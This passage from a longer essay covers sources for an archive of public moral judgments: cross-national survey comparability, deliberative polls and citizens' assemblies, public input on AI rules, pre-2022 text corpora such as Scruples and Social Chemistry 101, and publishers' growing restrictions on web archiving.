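The best-known argument over invariance concerns an index based partly on the World Values Survey's moral questions. The political scientist Christian Welzel developed it to measure what he calls emancipative values, meaning support for people's freedom to run their own lives. It combines 12 questions on four subjects: independence in children, equality for women, having a say in public life, and personal choice. The personal choice part uses the ten-point answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

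In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this index and some related ones. They found that answers to the questions were not related to one another in the same way across the world, and that the indices were comparable only among a group of mostly rich, long-established democracies. If they are right, a table that ranks Sweden above Jordan and Jordan above Nigeria on emancipative values may be comparing different things.

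Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the World Values Survey, replied that the test was wrong for this kind of index. Alemán and Woods assumed that one underlying attitude causes all 12 answers, which should then rise and fall together within each country. Welzel and Inglehart define emancipative values as the sum of the four parts. An exam in history and chemistry can produce a meaningful total even if pupils who do well in one subject don't do well in the other. Welzel and Inglehart also pointed out that the national averages closely track the things they should in theory, such as how democratic a country is.

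In 2021, Welzel and colleagues added that where nearly everyone condemns homosexuality, almost all the answers are 1, so they can hardly correlate with anything. The country would then fail the test because its people agree, not because they misunderstood the question. Bart Meuleman and colleagues answered that a link with democracy can't prove that a measure is comparable across countries. Their objection is reasonable, because if people in authoritarian countries give interviewers safer answers, this would lower their countries' scores and make the link with democracy look stronger than it is.

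Welzel is probably right that failing the test doesn't make national averages meaningless, and Alemán and Woods are right that the averages can't support fine rankings. The dispute matters less to an archive than to political scientists, because an archive doesn't need to combine the answers. It can keep each answer to each question, as the World Values Survey does, and let later researchers build whatever index they can defend.

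### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparisons use answers to the same concrete question, asked in the same words, in the same country and by the same method, at several dates. Kenya's change on divorce comes close to meeting this standard. Interviewers worked face to face in both years, and the 29-point fall is much too large to be sampling error, though we can't tell from two dates whether the decline was steady. Even when the wording stays the same, its meaning can change. "Homosexuality" brought different things to mind in 1973 and in 2018, so a comparison over five years is usually safer than one over fifty.

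Changes in survey method weaken comparisons over time. Pew now surveys Americans and Australians mainly online instead of by phone, and has moved from face-to-face interviews to the phone in Poland, Hungary, Italy and Greece. People may admit to an unpopular view more readily online than to an interviewer. Pew warns that the effect is negligible for some questions and pronounced for others, so a change of a few points in these countries may come entirely from the new method.

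When two countries differ very widely on a single concrete question, the direction of the difference is reliable. No plausible translation error would turn 5% into 96%. Fear of answering honestly might explain part of that gap, since Nigerian law punishes same-sex relations, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. A difference of five or ten points between two countries is much less certain, and so is a country's exact place in a ranking. Comparing countries on averages of several questions requires evidence of scalar invariance, or at least a check that the separate questions all differ in the same direction.

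Surveys can confirm each other's trends if each is compared with its own earlier results. Their percentages shouldn't be put on one graph unless someone has first matched the answer options, as with Pew and Gallup above.

### Missing reasons, reflection and questions

None of the five repeated surveys regularly asks people why they gave a moral verdict. People like Anna and Ben, who condemn the same meal for different reasons, would look identical in the data.

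Survey interviewers also provide no information or objections, and they rarely return to see whether an answer lasts, so the data can't show which answers are considered judgments. This matters less for questions that people have argued about all their lives, such as divorce, than for embryo research or cloning. Even the Dutch panel, with gaps of six to eight years between waves, can't distinguish a change of mind from the week-to-week wavering that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured. However, face-to-face interviews make AI-generated answers unlikely.

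Surveys can't show how opinion has changed on a question they never asked before. Evans and colleagues found that 53% of Americans rate their fellow citizens' morals as bad, the highest share in any of the 25 countries surveyed, but couldn't say whether this was new because Pew had never asked the question before. In a long-running survey, keeping an old question preserves a series but takes up space that a new question could have used. Gallup, for example, has tracked 16 of its 20 practices since the early 2000s.

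Pollsters also leave out questions whose answers seem obvious. Evans and Corichi focused on practices that are at least partly in dispute, not on acts such as murder and stealing that nearly everyone would condemn. That is sensible for a news report, but many moral changes begin with something that almost everyone takes for granted. The World Values Survey's questions about stealing, bribery and wife-beating would record the start of such a change, even though their answers may seem obvious now. An archive should reserve some questions for matters on which people now agree, including practices that hardly anyone yet thinks of as moral issues.

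## What deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies preserve

In a deliberative poll, organisers question a random sample of people, give them balanced information to discuss, and then question them again, so each person gives two dated sets of answers. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

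| Step | What happens | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and first questionnaire | A survey company recruits a random sample and asks for their opinions | Recruitment report, questionnaire, first answers |
| Briefing | Participants get arguments for and against each proposal, vetted by advisers who disagree with each other | Briefing booklet and videos |
| Small groups | About a dozen people, assigned at random, discuss the proposals with a neutral moderator and take no vote | Recordings or transcripts |
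| Expert sessions | Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views | Questions, video of the answers |
| Second questionnaire | Participants answer the same questions again in confidence and rate the event | Second answers, ratings |
| Control group | Other people answer both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions | Two more sets of answers |

The control group shows how far opinions would have moved anyway, because of the news or because people's answers normally vary when researchers repeat a question.

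### America in One Room

The best-known recent example took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how 526 registered US voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people formed the control group. Everyone rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of them.

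Some opinions changed a great deal. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democrats' support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. The control group hardly changed. Participants' feelings towards the other party also warmed by 13 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

Most of this had faded by July 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

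| Participants' average score | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall change looks small partly because participants moved right on the economy and left on everything else. About a third of the overall change remained after ten months, as did a little less than a third of the change on immigration. The new average held only on health care. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, the long-term effect on the overall score seemed to disappear.

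More surprisingly, when asked in October 2020 how they planned to vote, the participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group favored him by 4. The participants were slightly more liberal to begin with, so the weekend may not explain the whole gap, but a model that adjusted for their earlier views and backgrounds still underestimated support for Biden among people in the middle of the scale.

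These are mostly judgments about policy, not about right and wrong. A 2007 poll in Sofia came closer to a moral question. The share of participants who thought that Roma people should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21% after deliberation. But the share who said that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%, so participants' views of the Roma did not improve in every respect.

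### The Irish assembly on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly directly addressed the moral question of abortion. Like a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly gathers a roughly representative group to hear evidence and discuss it, but its members finish by voting on joint recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the Eighth Amendment. That constitutional clause gave a pregnant woman and "the unborn" an equal right to life and ruled out nearly all abortions.

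In secret ballots, 87% of the members who voted said that Ireland should not keep the clause in full. They also voted on possible grounds for lawful abortion: 89% would allow it in cases of rape, 72% for social or economic reasons, and 64% without any restriction as to reasons. These answers show which grounds members accepted, which a single question for or against abortion would not. In a referendum in May 2018, about 66% of voters chose to repeal the clause.

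The assembly published its ballot results and recommendations, the experts' papers, video of the public sessions and the roughly 13,000 submissions it received. The submissions are full of moral reasons, but people chose to send them and campaigns can generate them in bulk, so counting them would not show what the public thought. The members' own reasons are harder to recover, because they talked at private round tables and voted in secret. The official record also has no control group and no matching ballot from before the discussions, so a historian can't tell how many members changed their minds.

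### Whether the second answer deserves more weight

Participants in a deliberative poll answer a second time after hearing both sides and questioning experts, so their second answers should be closer to considered judgments than their first. This depends on whether they weighed the arguments or just went along with the group.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of real reconsideration in two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of people's opinions before and after. Ignoring ties, it is

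τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, they have converged but kept their order, so τ is 1. If they end at 5, 4 and 6, the spread is the same but the first two have swapped places, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, about 0.33. Deliberators' order changed more than the control group's on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other. This counts against the idea that everyone simply drifted towards the average. It doesn't prove that people reasoned well, since confusion would also change their order.

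Transcripts from a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, hint at the cause. Groups tended to move towards the positions that speakers supported, and the link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. New information made no comparable difference. This event had no control group, and the result is a correlation.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known reason for distrusting the second answer. Sunstein (2009) describes small groups of French citizens who liked their president and distrusted American intentions over foreign aid. After talking to each other, they liked him more and distrusted the United States more. Sunstein calls this group polarisation. Members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, and those who compare themselves with the others feel pressure to go along.

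Fishkin's team replies that deliberative polls are designed to prevent both. The briefing supplies arguments for the weaker side, random assignment mixes the groups, and participants don't have to tell each other their final opinions. The Dallas results fit this reply, since the parties moved significantly closer on 19 of the 26 divisive proposals. The team also found that partisans who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26. Some of that movement is to be expected, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the result held up against the control group. In the Meta polls, people with extreme views softened only marginally more than the controls did.

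*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), a broader test, also supports the reply. It examined 21 deliberative polls and found that groups did not routinely become more uniform, more extreme or closer to the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin is a co-author, though, and fees from his trademark on the method support his research centre, so more studies by outsiders would help. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation of all kinds, of which about half found more polarisation and half found less. How the organisers run the discussion probably matters a great deal.

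Moving towards the middle is not a sign of better moral judgment. A good discussion should have made people who were mildly opposed to slavery more strongly opposed.

The organisers could also sway people. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The organisers of a later event on climate change told the Stanford Woods Institute that participants rate the briefings very highly. Both answers rely on participants noticing any bias, and the chatbot experiments showed that people are poor at noticing what has influenced them. A stronger test would split the sample randomly in two and give each half briefings written by a different team.

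The briefing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because earlier deliberative polls found little or no change among people who only received the information. A cheap protocol in which participants read a summary at home may therefore be inadequate, since they may also need somebody to argue with.

Unequal speaking time is harder to rule out. On Stanford's online platform, people queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time, which limits monologues but does not make shy people join the queue. In the event with transcripts, participants who stayed silent on a topic shifted their opinions toward the speakers' almost as much as the others did, so people who talk can shape the opinions of those who don't. Alice Siu, who helped to run America in One Room, presents evidence that in well-structured discussions, people with more skill or status don't have more influence. But even if rich and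 poor had equal influence, a few talkative people of any background could still have more than everyone else.

Marina Lindell cites studies in which people with less knowledge tended to change their opinions more. This may be because they have the most to learn or because they are easier to sway.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think that fading undermines the second answer. They want to know what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and it has engaged with the competing arguments, and they expect memories to fade once people go back to their usual friends and news. That is a good defence of using the results to advise a government that autumn, but it is less convincing for moral judgments, where stability is one mark of a considered view. The reversion might mean that people forgot good reasons, or that they had agreed to things in Dallas that they never really believed. Organisers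 could find out more by showing people their second answers and reasons at the follow-up and asking whether they still accept them.

An archive should keep the answers from both before and after deliberation and label them clearly. The earlier answers are better evidence of what the public thought in September 2019. The later ones show what a cross-section of the public thought after that particular briefing and those conversations, and they probably deserve more weight as moral evidence if the participants' reasons are kept with them.

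### What is left in the archives

The survey data are easier to find than records of the conversations. The data behind the 2024 paper are openly available on the *American Political Science Review*'s Dataverse, an online repository. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's website has sections for briefing materials, questionnaires and data, but researchers who want the datasets must fill in a form explaining their purpose, according to its *Data* page. The lab's *America in One Room* page has results, briefing materials, videos and a long list of press coverage, but it doesn't list transcripts. Fishkin and colleagues mention a separate study of the reasoning in the transcripts, so they do exist.

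Even when researchers have transcripts, they can't always match them to participants' opinions. Goyal and colleagues could link each room's discussion to its members' answers at only one of their three events, and only for the eight survey questions that corresponded to the agenda. They analysed these links by group. For the Meta polls, the transcripts and questions did not correspond closely enough to be linked. To study why one person changed her mind, a later researcher would need her answers and what she and the others in her room said, all linked by the same anonymous code.

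Two public catalogues help people find such events, but they don't store individual answers, so they can't replace the original files. Participedia, an encyclopedia of public participation that anyone can edit, describes an event's purpose, organisers and methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a database of more than 700 deliberative exercises, with details such as the topic, the number of participants and how organisers recruited them.

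Summaries also introduce mistakes. The lab's table for a 2011 poll in South Korea shows agreement that unification with the North is "unnecessary" rising from 72% to 91%, while the share who thought it would benefit the South rose from 48% to 73%. The label should probably read "necessary", but only the Korean questionnaire could confirm it. For America in One Room, PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that people's policy views had mostly reverted "a year later", but participants last answered the policy questions after ten months. The error is small, but the date of each measurement matters when people held a judgment for less than a year.

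### Public input on AI's own rules

AI companies have also begun to ask the public how their systems should behave. The second of the two Meta polls, in 2023, covered rules for generative AI. It had 1,529 respondents, 44 opinion questions, balanced briefings and a control group, so it offers a rare record of opinion before and after deliberation, made in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people can submit short statements and vote on each other's. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a model on them.

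Anthropic published the resulting constitution, and the researchers released the underlying data. The data are more valuable for an archive, because the constitution was built from points of agreement and leaves out the statements that divided people. The statements are also in the participants' own words, unlike the values cards that GPT-4 wrote for Moral Graph Elicitation. But the process was closer to an open-ended survey than to a deliberative poll, because participants had no balanced briefing, did not talk with each other, and cast votes to agree or disagree, which recorded no reasons.

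OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, recorded more of people's reasoning. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible chatbot replies to requests on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then changed some passages of the Model Spec and released the dataset. Like the Anthropic exercise and Moral Graph Elicitation, the project mainly shows what people want from a chatbot, not what they think is right or wrong.

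The Habermas Machine uses AI in the deliberation itself. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system in *Science* in 2024, after experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the best predicted rankings overall, the members criticise it, and the language model revises it.

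Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues also found that the revised statements incorporated minority criticisms. The machine may therefore be a good way to find common ground.

Its group statements would make a poor baseline for human moral views. A model wrote them, and the system chose those it predicted people would endorse, which favours wording that hides disagreement. Participants gave their final ratings after reading the machine's text, so those ratings are affected too. Participants' initial opinions are much more useful, provided they wrote them without AI. An archive that includes this material should store those opinions separately from everything that followed, and mark which sentences the model wrote.

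## What text written before 2022 preserves

People wrote nearly all text from before ChatGPT's release, so most of it needs no labels showing which sentences a model wrote. It also goes back centuries, whereas the longest-running moral surveys began in the 1970s. But nobody chose its writers at random or asked them the same questions, so a researcher has to work out what each passage is evidence of before counting anything.

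### The main collections

Researchers call a large, defined collection of texts a corpus. Five are especially useful here.

| Collection | Contents | Approximate size | What its dates record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Copies of public web pages since 2007 | Over 300 billion pages | When the crawler fetched the page |
| Wayback Machine | Saved web pages since 1996 | Over one trillion pages | When the crawler or a user saved the page |
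| Wikipedia dumps | Articles and their surviving revisions since 2001 | Millions of articles in English alone | When an editor made each change |
| Project Gutenberg | Mostly books out of US copyright | Over 75,000 books | Often only when volunteers released the file |
| HathiTrust | Scanned books from university libraries | Over 18 million volumes | The year in the library catalogue |

Common Crawl, a non-profit that lets anyone download its copies of the web, is the easiest to process in bulk. The total given in beSpacific's *Common Crawl* counts many pages more than once. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages had addresses new to the project. The same essay could appear dozens of times, so a researcher has to remove duplicates and keep the earliest date. Until March 2025, the crawler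 cut files off at one mebibyte, or about a million characters of plain English. Few essays are that large, but a novel or a scanned court judgment can be.

The Wayback Machine shows how a web page looked on a particular day. The Internet Archive, the non-profit that runs it, began saving pages in 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025 (*One Trillion Web Pages Archived*, 2025). Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, says it now saves 800 million pages a day. These copies are most valuable when the originals have gone. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* cites a Pew study finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer online a decade later. In 2026 Salon, one of the first online magazines, announced that it was closing after 31 years. More than 250,000 of its articles survive in the Wayback Machine, according to the Internet Archive's *Preserving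 30 Years of Salon Journalism* (2026).

Wikipedia's dumps are downloadable copies of the encyclopedia. The fullest ones include old revisions, so a researcher can reconstruct the article on abortion as it stood on a given day in 2010. Editors are supposed to describe moral disputes without taking sides, so the articles are better evidence of which positions people knew about than of which they held. The talk pages, where editors argue over wording, contain more first-hand opinion.

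Publication dates for books need particular care. Project Gutenberg has often listed the day it released a file but not the year the book was first published, and a library catalogue may give the year of a reprint. HathiTrust has far more books than Gutenberg, but copyright prevents the public from reading most of the recent ones.

In 2023, the software engineer John Graham-Cumming started Low-Background Steel, a website that catalogues material from before generative AI. It links to Project Gutenberg and a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, among other sources. The site is named after steel made before nuclear explosions, which began in 1945, put radioactive particles into the air. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so new steel became slightly radioactive, and people who built sensitive radiation detectors looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships. Nobody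 can make more text from before generative AI either. However, background radiation fell after countries stopped testing bombs in the open air, while the share of new web pages written by AI has kept rising. Old texts also can't replace one another the way pieces of old steel can. If the letters of someone who had decided that it was wrong to eat meat are lost, a million recipes from 2021 can't replace them.

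### Incidental, solicited and formally reasoned text

Novelists, reporters and forum users express many moral views in passing. They aren't trying to please a researcher, and they reveal assumptions that no pollster would have thought to ask about. A newspaper food columnist who explained how to roast a chicken in 1955 presumably expected no moral objections from her readers. Her column is weak evidence of her own view, though, because she may never have considered whether eating chicken was wrong.

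Moral judgments are easier to interpret when somebody asked for them. Readers have sent their problems to the American advice column Dear Abby since 1956, and users of r/AmITheAsshole ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The question describes a particular act, and the reply usually gives a verdict and some reasons. But the person replying hears only one side, and a columnist also has to entertain her other readers.

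Court judgments, rabbinic responsa (rabbis' written answers to questions about Jewish law) and fatwas (opinions from scholars of Islamic law) are formally reasoned texts, and they come closest to considered judgments with reasons. In June 2022, New York's highest court ruled by five votes to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could not use habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The majority argued that the right belongs to human beings, and worried about the consequences for farming, pet ownership and medical research if it were extended to animals. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent. Wilson pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law denied them most other rights. A researcher in 2045 can read the verdict, the reasons, the main objections and the replies, all from the same day.

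Courts also meet several of Rawls's 1951 conditions for considered judgments. Judges normally have no personal stake in the case, look carefully into the facts and hear both parties. They fail his last condition, which rules out consciously applying principles, because that is their job. His later account drops this condition.

Judges answer legal questions, so their rulings can be a poor guide to their moral beliefs. The majority in Happy's case could have thought it wrong to keep an elephant in a zoo and still have ruled the same way. In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover described American judges who opposed slavery but returned fugitives to it.

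Religious rulings often deal with moral questions more directly. In the early 1980s Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox rabbi in New York, ruled that it was forbidden to confine calves and feed them on liquids to keep their meat pale, because they suffered for a colour that did not make the meat any better to eat. But he did not conclude that the meat itself was forbidden. This distinction between farming and eating was missing from the surveys of 2021. Feinstein's authority rested on his learning and on other Orthodox Jews' willingness to follow him.

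A fatwa doesn't bind the person who asked for it, although a government-appointed mufti may have political reasons for his answer. In 1903, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Muhammad Abduh, told Muslims in the Transvaal, in southern Africa, that they could eat meat from animals slaughtered by Christians, even though the Christians used a different method. His critics attacked the ruling in the press. A historian who had only the fatwa would know Abduh's reasons but not how controversial they were.

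Harvard's Caselaw Access Project has put more than six million American court decisions online, and the Responsa Project at Bar-Ilan University in Israel covers roughly 100,000 rabbinic responsa. The judges and rabbis who wrote them were nearly all highly trained men working within a tradition, so counting their verdicts would reveal little about public opinion. The collections are much better evidence of which arguments an educated person could have known in a given year, and which of those arguments an institution accepted.

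### Extracting judgments

A forum provides the clearest example of how to turn text into countable judgments. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) extracted 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts from posts on r/AmITheAsshole between November 2018 and April 2019. Much of the dataset's value comes from those dates, which precede the spread of chatbots, whereas the posts that Russo and colleagues took from the same forum date from 2024.

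Building an archive starts with selecting passages. Lourie and colleagues took posts and comments from Pushshift, a copy of Reddit made for research, and wrote rules to discard items that were deleted, very short or from moderators. In a sample checked by hand, 56.2% of posts and 20.5% of comments should have been discarded, and the rules sorted 99% of posts and 95% of comments correctly. Selection is harder for diaries and newspapers, because a writer can express a moral judgment without using moral words. A search for words like "wrong" or "shameful" would miss, for example, a diarist who wrote that she could no longer walk past the butcher's window.

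The collector then identifies the act and the verdict. On this forum the title usually names the act, and commenters vote with abbreviations such as NTA, which means the narrator is not the one in the wrong. The software turned 94.4% of the titles into short phrases like "not offering to pick up my friend" and searched the comments for variants of the abbreviations. It found 94% of the verdicts that blamed the other person but only 86% of those that blamed nobody, so its counts slightly overstate how often commenters blamed someone.

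The archive's builders also need to separate an author's own view from views the author reports or invents. In one of the stories, the narrator shuts the door on a salesperson and a friend calls this rude. Software that looked only for moral words could attribute the friend's opinion to the narrator, who thinks closing the door saved them both time. This is much harder with fiction. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes helping Jim escape from slavery is a sin and decides to go to hell for it, but Twain expects readers to see that Huck is doing right. A table of acts and verdicts needs separate columns for Huck's judgment and Twain's, and filling in Twain's requires knowledge of the whole book.

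Lourie and colleagues used five labels for verdicts: the author is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is wrong, nobody is wrong, or the commenter needs more information. They counted only direct replies to the post, to make the verdicts more relevant and independent, though commenters could still read what others had written. Each story's record contains a tally of verdicts but not the reasons for them, so an archive should keep each full comment beside its label.

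The last step is to check the labels. Lourie and colleagues compared the software's output with their own hand labels for 625 posts and 625 comments. If people do the labelling, at least two should label the same passages. Suppose two labellers agree on 85% of passages about meat, and each marks 20% as condemning it. Labelling at random in those proportions would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so Cohen's kappa is only (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

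Anyone building an archive should find out why agreement is low before trying to raise it. If two labellers disagree about whether a diarist condemned eating meat, at least one has probably misread her, or the passage is ambiguous. But disagreement between commenters about whether someone was rude to a salesperson is part of what the archive is meant to preserve.

Even when the labels are accurate, a story may have few of them. The median story in *Scruples* has eight verdicts. If six of eight commenters blame the narrator, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of similar commenters who would blame the narrator is about 35% to 97%. The salesperson's story has only seven verdicts, all blaming the salesperson.

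### When the labels are newer than the text

Some datasets attach new judgments to old text. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations: 30,000 titles from r/AmITheAsshole, 32,000 from a confessions forum, 12,000 Dear Abby headlines and 30,000 sentences from a short-story collection. They left out the r/AmITheAsshole votes and Dear Abby's answers. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about the situations, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old.

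For a post about withdrawing a friend's wedding invitation, crowd workers wrote one rule that this is reasonable if the friendship has ended and another that it is tacky. Neither rule comes from the person who posted or the users who replied. Workers also estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, so an entry marked as a common belief records a guess about public opinion, not a poll result. Forbes and colleagues say the project covers norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. It is a useful record of what crowd workers thought around 2020, but a rule may have been written much later than the Dear Abby headline it is attached to.

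*Scruples* also has a part of this kind, for which Lourie and colleagues paired 10,000 actions from the titles and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose the less ethical one. All five workers who judged one pair thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The researchers had screened workers by estimating their reliability from how much they agreed with each other. This probably excluded careless workers, but it could also have excluded careful ones with unusual moral views.

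An archive could avoid the confusion by giving every label its own author and date. The original post from 2018, the replies from that week and a researcher's summary from 2020 would then be three separate records.

### What distorts the counts

Prolific writers can dominate a corpus. If 95 people comment once and five people comment 100 times each, the five write 84% of the comments. In 2015, Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds showed that a single prolific author could also noticeably affect word frequencies in Google Books, which counts each book about equally regardless of how many people read it. If the archive keeps a stable code for each author, a researcher can cap the number of passages from each writer or weight the passages so that every writer counts equally.

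Frequent commenters are more useful for studying individuals. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) focuses on the 30 users who commented most on the forum posts in *Social Chemistry 101*. Their comments span many cases, so a researcher could look for patterns in one person's judgments that a single reply would not reveal.

Popular stories create a similar imbalance. Stories in *Scruples* have a mean of about 19 verdicts, more than twice the median, because a few attracted thousands. Adding up all the verdicts would let those stories dominate, so a researcher interested in typical cases should calculate percentages for each story and then average them.

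An ironic passage can state the opposite of what its writer believes. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommended that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. Software that extracted acts and verdicts literally would list him as a supporter of cannibalism. Human readers know the essay's reputation as satire, but they have no such background for an anonymous sarcastic comment from 2012. Labellers should be able to mark a passage as possibly ironic and see the surrounding text before they decide.

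The people whose writing survives were never a random sample of the population. For most of history few people could write and fewer could publish, and the people who judge strangers on Reddit may be unusual in other ways. Where surveys and text cover the same question in the same years, a researcher can compare them. If newspaper columns grew more accepting of same-sex relationships several years before answers to the General Social Survey did, she would have some idea of how far columnists differed from the public. She could not check text from 1850 this way, because it predates opinion surveys.

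Edits and deletions also change the record. Forum users sometimes rewrite a post after reading the replies, so the surviving version may not be the one that people judged. Lourie and colleagues recovered the original wording from a bot that copies each post into the comments, and discarded posts whose copies they couldn't find. People condemned by hundreds of strangers also have a good reason to delete their posts. The remaining posts may therefore make narrators look better than they were, although *Scruples* doesn't measure this. Keeping a post that its writer deleted raises a question of consent, which a later section discusses.

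### Shrinking access

Since 2025, publishers and platforms have made old text harder to save and use, mainly because they don't want AI companies to train on it. Many use robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should avoid. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive in January 2026, and 382 by May. Of the sites counted in May, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States.

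The increase is partly due to Nieman Lab checking sites and crawlers that its January count had left out. The Wayback Machine's director says it doesn't use one of the crawler names on Nieman Lab's list, so some of these sites may not be blocking anything. The New York Times, however, actively refuses the Internet Archive's crawlers and added one of them to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Financial Times and Reddit have also restricted what the Internet Archive can save, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*.

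It is unclear how much AI training these blocks prevent. Nieman Lab found no publisher that could confirm an AI company had taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* quotes Forbes as saying there is evidence that the Wayback Machine has been used in training. Both claims can be true. In 2023 the Washington Post found pages from the Wayback Machine's address in C4, a training dataset Google made from Common Crawl, but this does not show that a company copied any particular newspaper from the Wayback Machine. The Baltimore Banner allows the crawlers for ChatGPT and Claude but blocks the Internet Archive's because a chatbot might find its stories in the Wayback Machine and fail to credit the paper.

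Pages that a crawler saved in 2015 survive if the site blocks it today, but the crawler can no longer go back for a 2015 column it missed. Some restrictions also affect copies that already exist. The Guardian doesn't block the crawlers, but it filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to The Week. Those copies may be safe but useless to most researchers.

Paid databases fill part of the gap. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) notes that publishers are generally happy to let ProQuest and LexisNexis index their articles. A historian at a wealthy university may notice little difference, but one without a subscription will. Licences may also forbid the bulk copying that extraction requires.

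Some text has disappeared from the websites that published it. In October 2026, many articles on abortion, rape and pornography vanished from Jezebel, a feminist website, including an interview with a woman who had an abortion at 32 weeks after learning that her baby could not survive. Mother Jones' *The mysterious disappearance (and reappearance) of Jezebel's archives* (2026), by a former Jezebel reporter, cites people familiar with the company who said that the publisher was deleting articles from a list of 4,000 with headlines unsuitable for advertisers. The publisher appeared to dispute this, and the articles later reappeared. If the account is right, the deletions targeted the subjects most useful to an archive of moral judgments, which would make such an archive misleading in a way that random losses would not.

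Court rulings have also restricted access to books. Publishers won a lawsuit against the Internet Archive in 2023 over its lending of scanned books, and the Archive lost its appeal in 2024. *Internet Archive milestone* (O'Toole, 2025), a post to a mailing list for language researchers, reports that more than 500,000 of the Archive's books cannot be borrowed. Most older books should be unaffected because their copyright has expired. The ruling mainly hurts research on the later twentieth century, whose books are too recent for Project Gutenberg and often too old to have an electronic edition.

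Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access to its data in 2023, so researchers can no longer extend *Scruples* by Lourie and colleagues' method. Even open collections are becoming harder to use in bulk. The Internet Archive's *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) explains that its protections against floods of automated requests sometimes block human readers by mistake. Common Crawl's coverage may also be narrowing. Its August 2026 crawl reached 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), down from 45.5 million in February (*February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), although the number of pages hardly changed. Neither announcement gives a cause, and two crawls are too few to establish a trend.

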